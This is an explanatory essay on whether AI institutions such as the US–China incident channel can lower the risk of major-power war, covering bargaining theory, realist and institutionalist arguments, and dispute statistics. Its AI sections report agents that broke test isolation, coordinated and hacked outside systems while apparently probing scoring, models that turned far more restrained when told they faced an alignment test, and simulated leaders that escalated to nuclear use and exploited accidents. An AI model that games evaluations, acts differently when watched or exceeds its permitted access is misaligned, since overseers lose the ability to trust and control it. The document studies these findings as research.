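# Can international AI institutions reduce the risk of war between major powers?

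## International AI bodies and why states fight

International AI institutions are the bodies, treaties, standing dialogues and communication channels through which states govern AI. Governments have started to build them while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI, and some advocates hope they will also make war between major powers less likely. A major power is a state able to fight a large war far from home, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Open wars between such states are rare, so researchers who study conflict statistically tend to count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another.

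An institution can lower the risk of war only if it addresses a cause of war. A hotline, for example, may clear up a misunderstanding, but it does little to stop a government that understands its rival well and wants to attack now because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war.

### What counts as an AI institution

Political scientists disagree about what an institution is. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) defines institutions as negotiated rules for how states should cooperate and compete, which states must choose to obey. Robert Keohane's definition includes formal organizations, while Oran Young, as *International Security Institutions* notes, separates rules from organizations. Writers on AI mostly mean organizations. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of forty-nine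 proposals for new bodies, counts formal organizations such as the World Trade Organization, treaty secretariats and loose groupings such as the G7 as institutions, but excludes treaties that create no organization. That definition is too narrow for questions of war, because a hotline between two government offices may matter more in a crisis than an organization with its own headquarters and staff.

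Maas and Villalobos sort institutions by function into seven models. One model is the scientific consensus-building body, which establishes what experts agree on and leaves the response to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. France and Canada used this model in 2018 when they proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI, a plan that led to the Global Partnership on AI. Critics point out that the climate panel built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, and that scientists agree on much less about the risks of AI.

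Governments build political consensus and set norms in forums such as the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI. These forums often decide by consensus, which lets any one member block a decision, so a wide membership tends to produce either delay or an agreement with very little substance.

Coordinating policy and regulation goes further, into domestic law. Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's oversight of AI meets an agreed standard. Uncertified jurisdictions would face trade barriers. National regulators would do the day-to-day supervision, which would expose fewer industrial secrets than foreign inspections.

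Enforcement bodies aim to stop a dangerous activity or keep it within limits, and the usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman and colleagues proposed an equivalent for very advanced AI, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Such an agency depends on verification, the methods parties use to check that others keep an agreement. Much of the discussion concerns compute, the specialised chips and processing time used to train and run AI models, because a large data centre is easier to find than a piece of software. Maas and Villalobos also place confidence-building measures under the enforcement model, meaning steps such as notifications or conduct rules that make intentions clearer without limiting weapons.

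Stabilization and emergency response is the model closest to the problem of war. Its main example dates from September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel, an agreed line with named offices on each side for warning another government about a dangerous AI event. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House text uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese one uses "AI". SI has been the US government's term since that month for what others call AI, and it does not imply that any system exceeds human ability. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the two governments as establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

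International joint research pools money and talent. The non-profit network LAION has called for a publicly overseen facility with at least 100,000 advanced processors, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN. Miotti's more radical proposal would forbid the most advanced AI systems everywhere except in one secure international laboratory. Other proposed institutions would instead spread access to AI and its benefits. Ho and colleagues' proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would use pooled funds to buy or build AI systems and share the benefits with states that lack such systems, at the risk of spreading technology with military uses.

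Few of these designs were mainly meant to address war between major powers, and most remain proposals. Judging how they could affect the risk of war requires a theory of how wars start.

### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars recur despite the losses they cause. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thinks the second explanation is very important in practice, but he sets both aside to ask why two governments that weigh the losses and act in their states' interest would ever fight.

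War destroys lives and money, so whatever division of territory or influence it produces, both states would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. An explanation of war must therefore identify what prevented such an agreement. Each side's expectation of gain does not explain this, and the absence of a world government explains only why states are able to use force.

Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 1 in total, such as a territory, and let *x* be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting also does damage worth *a* to A and *b* to B, so war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any settlement in which *x* is more than *p* − *a* to war. B keeps 1 − *x*, so it prefers any settlement in which *x* is less than *p* + *b*. The values of *x* between these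 two limits are called the bargaining range, and both states prefer any division within it to war.

Suppose that state A would win a war against state B with probability 0.6, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 − 0.1). Those values add up to 0.8 because war would destroy the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the stake leaves both states better off than fighting would.

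The width of the range is *a* + *b*, whatever the balance of power. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9 and would still be 0.2 wide. The weaker state would get a worse deal, but one it still prefers to war. The range narrows if the damage from war falls relative to the value of the prize. Fearon measures that damage against what each side hopes to win, so if two governments came to believe that an enormous amount depended on a dispute, the same damage would count for less and they would have less room to settle.

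The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. And the stake must be divisible. None of these is very demanding, so Fearon concludes that a settlement usually exists and that explaining a war requires explaining why the two sides missed it.

#### Private information

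One reason states fight is that they disagree about who would win. In the example above, A's true chance of winning is 0.6. If B believes it is only 0.3, B expects war to be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and will concede at most 0.4. A, which knows its own strength, wants at least 0.5, so B's mistake alone has removed the range of deals both would accept. If B instead put A's chance at 0.5, it would concede up to 0.6, leaving a narrow range from 0.5 to 0.6. In general, the range disappears once A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by at least the combined cost of war, here 0.2.

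B has no reason to believe A, even when A tells the truth. If A could persuade B that A's chance of winning was 0.8, B would concede as much as 0.9, so A gains from exaggerating. B knows this and cannot tell an honest statement from a bluff. Sometimes a state has the opposite incentive and hides a strength that would lose its value once the rival prepared for it. Fearon calls the underlying problem private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or misrepresent.

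Fearon also considers the possibility that, because war is complicated, analysts in two countries may honestly reach different conclusions about what a new technology will do on the battlefield. He excludes this from his theory on the strict assumption that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But if governments do disagree in this way about AI, an international institution could bring their estimates closer with a shared technical assessment, without anyone having to give up a secret.

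#### Commitment problems and indivisible stakes

Two states may also fail to settle even when both know everything relevant, because one would later have the power and motive to break the deal. This is a commitment problem, and preventive war is an example. In Fearon's account, preventive war becomes rational when a declining state cannot trust a rising one to honor its concessions once it has grown strong. He argues that a change in the balance of power is not sufficient to cause such a war, since the rising state could in principle offer concessions now and later.

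The last possible explanation for war is that the parties cannot divide what they are disputing. Fearon finds this logically sound but unconvincing in most cases. His example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could take, and the dispute over it led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can add money, concessions on other issues or turn-taking to almost any bargain. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. When states do not make such deals, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

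In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) accepts that these conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. Rivals are nearly always uncertain about each other, yet most of the time they do not fight. On his argument, explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a single crisis that passes quietly is very weak evidence about whether an institution involved in it helped. An institution could still change the odds of war, but showing this would require evidence from many disputes.

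### Would rival states let an institution help?

An institution could in principle convey honest information or make a promise harder to break. Institutionalists and realists, two schools of international relations, have long argued over whether it can do so between rivals. Both schools assume that states pursue their own interests and that no higher authority enforces agreements between them.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argue that institutions supply information, make commitments more credible and give states an obvious point to settle on when several deals are possible. Their argument about security starts from the realist premise that a state unsure of its rival's intentions plans for the worst. If the rival is not hostile, such planning is wasteful and sometimes dangerous. Better information lets a government plan for what is likely.

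The standard illustration of the commitment problem is the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both end up worse off if both cheat. Mearsheimer explains how institutions are supposed to solve this problem, though he rejects the institutionalist conclusion. In his account, rules bring the same states together repeatedly, so a cheater puts future gains at risk. Rules also link separate issues, which lets the victim retaliate on a different one. Monitoring makes it more likely that states will detect cheating and gives the victim time to protect itself. Standing arrangements also make each new agreement easier to negotiate and monitor.

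Mearsheimer's first objection is that a state may have no chance to respond to cheating in military affairs. A state that loses a trade concession can retaliate next year, but one that discovers a hidden weapon too late may already have lost the war. His second objection concerns relative gains. A government may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more, because the rival can turn the difference into military power. This worry remains even if nobody can cheat. Both objections rest on a broader claim that powerful states create institutions to keep or increase their power, so institutions reflect the distribution of power without adding much to it. He credits NATO with helping to prevent a third world war but attributes the peace to the balance of power between the two superpowers, which the alliance reflected.

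Keohane and Martin reply that concern with relative gains should have little effect where the joint benefits are large or where more than two states take part. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because the most important competition is largely between two states. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, describes the American lead as small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Warnings about accidents are easier to agree on than limits, because they can help both sides avoid a crisis without obviously giving either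 an advantage.

If Mearsheimer is right, states should obey rules mainly when they would have acted the same way without them, and institutions should weaken or change when the underlying balance of power shifts. Keohane and Martin expect states to behave differently depending on whether an institution exists and how it is designed, even when power and interests are the same. They admit that this is hard to test, because researchers must separate an institution's effects from those of the conditions that led states to build it. They suggest studying cases where conditions changed quickly but institutions did not, or where similar shocks hit regions with different institutions.

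Early evidence gave the institutionalists some support. In 1990 Mearsheimer predicted that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. Five years later both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, which found that compliance depended on how the rules were written and that requirements for ships' tanks sharply reduced deliberate discharges. But shipping rules and an alliance among friends are very different from relations between two rivals in a military crisis. Statistical comparisons of many pairs of states test more directly whether institutions reduce the risk of war.

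In a separate reply to Mearsheimer, Ruggie (1995) observed that American policymakers after 1945 pursued their own institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, despite opposition from realists at home. This shows that policymakers chose these designs, but not that their choice kept the peace.

Keohane and Martin do not claim that institutions work regardless of power, or that they always make war less likely. Logan, in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, treats this concession as settling the argument and quotes Mearsheimer's verdict that realism has "swallowed up" its rival. That verdict goes too far. Although power determines which settlements are acceptable in the bargaining model, an institution may still affect whether two governments find one and keep to it. This effect would be modest and conditional but still worth having. The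 table shows where each cause of war might leave room for it.

| Cause of war | What an institution could do | AI example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information about strength or resolve | Carry warnings, produce shared assessments, open activities to inspection | The US–China incident channel | States can gain from bluffing and secrecy |
| Commitment problem | Check compliance and raise the cost of breaking a deal | An inspection agency like the one Altman and colleagues proposed | Discovery may come too late |
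| Indivisible stake | Arrange side payments, linked deals or shared ownership | A joint laboratory or pooled access to AI systems | The leading state may refuse to share |

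## How AI could bring major powers to war

AI could help start a war between major powers in at least four ways. One state might attack because it expects a rival's AI to give that rival lasting superiority. A state might misjudge how strong its rival already is and push a dispute too far. Automated systems might escalate a crisis faster than leaders can stop it. Or an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might break into another country's computers and lead the victim to believe a government ordered the attack.

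Only parts of these accounts are based on observed events. Laboratories' AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the US military plans to link its nuclear command system to a network that uses AI to sort incoming information. The claim that a government would start a preventive war over AI rests on theory, expert judgment and role-playing games.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

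Adding a second period to Fearon's bargaining model shows how an expected shift in power can rule out a peaceful deal.

Suppose state A is stronger than state B today but expects B's AI to reverse the balance. A would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.2 later. The states divide a stake worth 1 in each of these two periods, and A cares equally about both. The winner of a war now would keep the whole stake in both periods. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.1, and B proposes how to divide the stake.

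If A fights now, it expects 0.8 in each of the two periods, minus 0.1 for the cost of the war, for a total of 1.5. If A waits, B will later offer only what A could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Even if B hands over the whole stake today, peace brings A only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so A does better by attacking.

The war is still wasteful. If B could bind itself to give A 0.8 of the stake in both periods, A would get 1.6 without fighting. B would keep 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it could expect from a war now if B also lost 0.1 from the fighting. But once B is strong, it can offer A only 0.1 and keep 0.9, and A can foresee this.

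Peace is possible only if A's later chance of winning is at least 0.6. A could then expect at least 0.5 in the second period. Added to the whole stake in the first period, that gives A at least the 1.5 it would get from war. A settlement is therefore possible if A's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but not if it falls to 0.2. This is why it matters so much whether AI would change the military balance gradually or all at once.

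While the cost of war is small, raising it does not reduce A's incentive to attack. If fighting costs A 0.15 instead of 0.1, A gains less from attacking now, but B can also offer it less later, and the two effects cancel out. Above 0.2, a higher cost does reduce the incentive, because B cannot push A's later share below zero. At a cost of 0.6, attacking yields 1.0, no more than taking the whole stake today and nothing afterwards. Nuclear retaliation would cost far more than that in almost any dispute. A preventive war between nuclear powers thus requires a leader who expects to escape retaliation, who thinks the stake is enormous, or who believes that a limited strike on a rival's AI projects would stay limited.

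*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to bring major powers to war. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In one essay, Fearon doubts that it would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. A first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. A state without AGI would therefore remain dangerous to invade, and Fearon sees no military leap large enough to justify a preventive attack.

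Applied to the example, Fearon's argument is that A's position would not collapse. His argument is strongest for invasion and other threats to a state's survival, and weaker for disputes over smaller stakes, where a nuclear threat is harder to believe. He also accepts that if AGI weakened existing nuclear forces, the race to rebuild them could itself be dangerous.

But leaders act on what they believe, which may be wrong. In an essay in the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Suppose A's chance of winning a later war is actually 0.65. Peace could then give A as much as 1.55, slightly more than war. But if A's advisers put the chance at 0.5, they would value peace at no more than 1.4 and recommend attacking.

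Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework of the variables that shape the pressure to attack preventively. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, leaders who do not know what AGI would do may feel an especially strong urge to act, or they may refuse to take a huge risk over a danger whose size and timing remain unclear. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from RAND's work that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, then informing policymakers about it carries a risk, although keeping them ignorant is not an attractive alternative.

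Role-playing games offer a little evidence about how people might behave. In one game, teams play technology firms and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports, from the developers' account, that teams playing governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. But players risk nothing when they attack, and a game about an AI race encourages them to treat the race as decisive. The result shows that people find the argument for a preventive attack easy to follow, but not how often real leaders would act on it.

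If rivals cannot believe a rising state's promise, one remedy is to make the promise more credible. In the example, B would have to guarantee A the whole stake today and half of the stake in the second period. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly commit not to use a decisive AI advantage to crush its adversaries. This would be hard if those adversaries were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. According to the paper, they would more likely be unsure, and modest reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

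Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. This would improve the declining state's chance of winning later, giving it less reason to gamble on war now. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the US–China race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue unintended goals, could create conditions for cooperation. These arguments about incentives depend heavily on the values that the analyst assigns to winning, losing and disaster.

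### Misjudging a rival's strength

A state that underestimates its rival offers too little in a dispute, and the rival may then prefer to fight. Governments have always had trouble judging one another's armies, and AI could make this harder because much of what determines a country's capability is difficult to observe from outside.

Companies and governments already make informed estimates of how much compute their competitors have, Miles Brundage notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Advanced chips are easier to track because they come from a few very expensive factories. But even a complete record of where the world's chips are would not show who controls them, since a country may control a data center on another's territory. Nor would it show whether the chips serve civilian or military purposes, which an observer outside the building probably cannot tell either. And a laboratory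 that discovers a better training method can get more out of the same hardware.

Inspectors could take physical measurements of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that they could use neutron readings to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument shows what an AI system will do. Researchers are studying how these systems work internally, but experts do not yet agree that any method is conclusive.

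Washington and Beijing could look at the same data centers and reach different conclusions about who is ahead. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, links this to escalation. If AI changes military power, it also changes how states perceive the balance, and those perceptions can lead them into a conflict that neither side intended. The usual incentives to bluff or conceal would add to the confusion.

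Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks racing pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and security, and that the pace is itself destabilizing. Kreps's argument depends on the race becoming more transparent as well as faster. Competitors have strong reasons to keep their best methods secret, so a faster race could easily leave less time to correct mistakes without making them less likely.

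Outsiders cannot observe everything about a country's AI, and the bargaining model explains why this is dangerous. The claim that it could lead to war is still an inference, not based on a past crisis in which a government misjudged a rival's AI.

### Escalation too fast for leaders to stop

Two governments may fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war if their forces start fighting before anyone can propose it. Military AI could leave them less time to negotiate. One side uses software to detect threats and recommend responses faster, and the other does the same because it fears being too slow. Officers on both sides then have less time to question a recommendation, and a false alarm can set off a response that looks to the rival like a deliberate attack. CSIS calls this danger "flash wars."

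AI is already part of military planning. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, a 2022 plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. AI is supposed to organize and analyze incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The plan also includes integrating nuclear command, control and communications. Software could therefore influence what a commander sees before deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, even if it did not make the decision itself.

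Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation might appeal most to a weaker state that fears losing ground. The paper also acknowledges that handing decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational. That would depend on how AI systems behave in a crisis, which researchers have begun to test with language models.

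#### What language models do in simulated crises

The newest of these experiments, Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either high or low. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin ran all 32 combinations ten times per model with an extra sentence announcing a test of alignment with human values, and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 answers.

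That sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. A military that tests a model openly may therefore find it more restrained than it would be in use, and an international body that certified models for military purposes would face the same difficulty. The results do not prove that the models were deceiving anyone.

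*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covered far more situations. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to create 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

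Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Actual use stayed below 2 percent for every model. The average for threats and use combined was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so it does not necessarily show bias.

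The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants advice in a crisis. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two models also declined to cooperate with arms control about 70 percent of the time. That finding calls for some caution, because the models could only choose whether to cooperate. In a small follow-up that let models reject both options, all 14 answers that did so proposed cooperation with conditions.

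The language an AI model works in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models an imaginary contest in which only their own side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate and a launch guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93 percent of runs with English reasoning and 37 percent with Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

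The contest was deliberately extreme, and its prompt left out civilians and morality, so these rates don't predict what would happen in a real crisis. But they do suggest that two governments could get different advice by asking the same model the same question in different languages.

Those experiments tested single decisions. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 multi-turn games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

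In 95 percent of the simulated games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made its chosen attacks more severe. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves. No model made a concession, even when losing badly.

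GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios. If the deadlines did cause the difference, a tool that seems cautious in peacetime exercises could recommend something very different in a crisis when leaders have only hours to decide.

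In every game about a rising and a declining state, Payne also found that models produced arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. This adds little support to the case for preventive war, because the scenario included a warning to the rising state that its opportunity might not return.

None of these experiments tested a military's actual command system, and most did not compare the models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite one earlier US–China war game in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. The experiments show that language models can give escalatory and inconsistent advice, but they do not show whether officials would follow it.

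### An intrusion mistaken for a state attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

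OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until July 20. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could not have told anyone what had happened. If a foreign ministry had asked the US government about the attack during that week, the government could have honestly denied American involvement and been wrong.

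Laboratory agents also entered a government system in 2026, the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither case shows how a rival major power would respond, since one victim was a private company and the other was Australia.

A more dangerous version could begin, for example, during a dispute over Taiwan, when an AI agent from an American laboratory enters a Chinese military network while pursuing an unrelated task. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. They must decide whether it was an accident, espionage or preparation for an attack. If the two countries have already threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, the hostile explanations will seem more plausible. China then retaliates, and the United States, unaware of the intrusion, sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

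The agents' break-ins and the delay in identifying their source are documented, but the mistaken retaliation is conjecture. Payne's simulation suggests why such a mistake would be hard to correct. On each turn, there was a small chance that the simulation would replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model would know it was an accident. Such accidents occurred at least once in 86 percent of the games. Some models then tried to take advantage of the accident, reasoning that their opponent would now think them reckless and might back down.

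A government that ordered an intrusion would have good reason to call it an accident. A message through the US–China incident channel would therefore be most convincing if it arrived before the other side discovered the intrusion, or if it included technical records that the other side could check for itself.

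## What statistics show about international organizations and armed conflict

The US–China incident channel is too new to have a record in real crises. Other international organizations have existed for decades, and political scientists have used their membership lists to look for an effect on armed conflict. In most of this research, they take each pair of states in each year, count the organizations both belong to, and record whether a militarized dispute broke out between them.

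Pairs of states that belong to more of the same international organizations often have fewer disputes, but the pattern changes with the period, the kind of organization and the statistical method. Two narrower findings have more support. Members of a few highly structured security organizations have fewer disputes with one another, and disputes tend to end sooner between states that share many memberships. Hardly any of this evidence comes from wars between major powers, which are too rare for a statistical test.

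### Counting shared memberships

In 1795 Immanuel Kant argued that representative government, trade and international law could together produce lasting peace. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) tested the part about law by counting the international organizations to which both states in a pair belonged. The study covered 1950 to 1985 and included only pairs that shared a border or contained at least one of five major powers, since most other pairs had little opportunity to fight. This gave 19,752 observations, each of one pair in one year. An average pair shared 33 organizations, and the most connected pair shared 129.

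Russett and colleagues compared each year's disputes between pairs of states with the number of international organizations each pair had shared a year earlier. They controlled for how democratic the two states were, how much they traded, economic growth, relative military strength, alliances and shared borders. For two neighboring states that were otherwise average, the chance of a dispute was 9.3 percent a year. Raising the number of shared organizations by one standard deviation, a measure of how much pairs typically differ, lowered that chance to 7.2 percent, a fall of 23 percent. Making both states fully democratic lowered it to 6.1 percent.

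In this model, one more shared organization would lower a pair's yearly risk only slightly, from 9.3 to about 9.2 percent. The model gives each pair a score and converts it into a probability using the bell-shaped normal curve. A score of about −1.32 corresponds to the 9.3 percent chance. Each additional shared organization subtracts 0.008 from the score, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.003. A 7.2 percent chance corresponds to a score of about −1.46, so the 23 percent reduction requires roughly 17 more organizations.

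That figure is for an average organization, but organizations differ greatly. Russett and colleagues gave a technical agency the same weight as NATO, although they admit that many of the bodies they counted have little to do with security. They argue that any ranking would have been arbitrary, and they expected a dense network of varied bodies to do the most for peace.

North Korea, North Vietnam and Cuba lacked usable economic data, so the sample leaves out some of the pairs of states that fought in the Korean and Vietnam wars. Russett and colleagues think this weakened their result, because these three states belonged to few organizations and were often in conflict. They may be right, but the sample still lacks some of the period's most serious fighting.

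A later test did not confirm that shared memberships prevent disputes. In *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, Shannon, Morey and Boehmke extended the period to 2000 and analyzed 55,048 yearly observations containing 1,669 disputes. For every ten additional organizations that a pair of countries shared, the estimated effect on the start of a dispute was 0.018, with a standard error of 0.013. The estimate is negative in the paper's text but positive in its table. With either sign, it is too small relative to its standard error to show an effect. They also found no clear effect when they counted only disputes that killed soldiers.

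Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers handle time. Nearly all states joined more organizations over the decades, so a general decline in conflict could look like an effect of membership. A pair of states that has been at peace for many years is also likely to stay at peace, whatever organizations it belongs to. When Shannon and colleagues controlled only for the number of years since 1950, shared memberships appeared to reduce disputes. When they also controlled for the time since a pair's last dispute, the effect disappeared. Russett and colleagues made a similar correction for years of peace in their own data, but it strengthened their result.

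The effect may also have changed after the Cold War. Researchers who allowed the effect to vary over time, using data on pairs of states from 1948 to 2000, find that shared memberships were associated with fewer disputes during the Cold War and with more afterward. One possible reason is that Cold War organizations mostly brought friendly states together. Only about 10 percent were open to nearly all states, and many of the rest belonged to one of the two blocs. When the blocs dissolved and organizations admitted former adversaries, shared membership became a much weaker sign that two governments were on good terms.

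### Which organizations make a difference

Counting all international organizations together could hide an effect that only some of them have, so in 2004 Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom divided them by how much they could do. Minimal organizations hold meetings and gather information. Structured ones have an executive or a bureaucracy that carries out policy, while interventionist ones can also mediate, arbitrate or put pressure on a member, for example by withholding a loan. According to Shannon and colleagues, only the most structured organizations and those concerned with security made disputes less likely to start. Boehmer and his co-authors also found cohesive organizations, whose members want similar things, more promising.

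By that standard, most AI forums are minimal organizations. They hold meetings and publish principles but cannot enforce decisions. The statistical evidence gives little reason to expect them to prevent conflict, though it does not prove that they are useless.

Shannon and colleagues asked which cause of war an organization might address. One of their measures covers highly structured bodies with a security mandate, a category taken from Boehmer and his co-authors, because these bodies could supply information about members' strength and resolve. The other counts highly structured bodies that call for peaceful settlement and can intervene in members' disputes, which should help with commitment problems. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative number in the middle column means fewer disputes, and a positive number in the last column means shorter ones.

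| Organizations that both states belong to | Effect on the start of disputes | Effect on how soon disputes end |
|---|---|---|
| All organizations | 0.018 (0.013), no clear effect | 0.079 (0.037), shorter disputes |
| All organizations, deadly disputes only | −0.031 (0.021), no clear effect | 0.164 (0.045), shorter disputes |
| Bodies that address commitment problems | −0.045 (0.169), no clear effect | 0.918 (0.402), shorter disputes |
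| Bodies that supply information | −0.919 (0.282), fewer disputes | 0.163 (0.826), no clear effect |

The sizes of these estimates can't be compared across rows, because a pair of countries could share 107 organizations in total but at most eight that address commitment problems and three that supply information.

Shannon and colleagues emphasize the results on duration, and conclude that organizations shorten disputes by making agreements easier to trust. But the last row suggests that bodies with good information about their members may stop disputes from starting, which would support proposals for shared technical assessments and inspections of AI.

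The two measures do not separate information from commitment very well. The only five organizations counted as suppliers of information (the European Union, NATO, the United Nations, the Warsaw Pact and the Western European Union) are also among the 27 counted as addressing commitment problems. The members of four of the five were mostly allies or close partners already, and the estimates for the start of disputes do not control for alliances. In Russett and colleagues' data, being allied was associated with a 37 percent lower risk of a dispute. The information result could therefore mean only that allies rarely threaten one another.

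#### Shorter disputes

The effect on duration is modest for most pairs. If all pairs were ranked by the number of organizations they share, moving from a quarter of the way up the list to three-quarters would mean going from 17 shared organizations to 36. According to Shannon and colleagues, this increase lowers the proportion of disputes lasting at least 100 days by about 5 percentage points. The reduction is 29 points if a pair goes from sharing no organizations to 107, but very few real pairs could make such a change.

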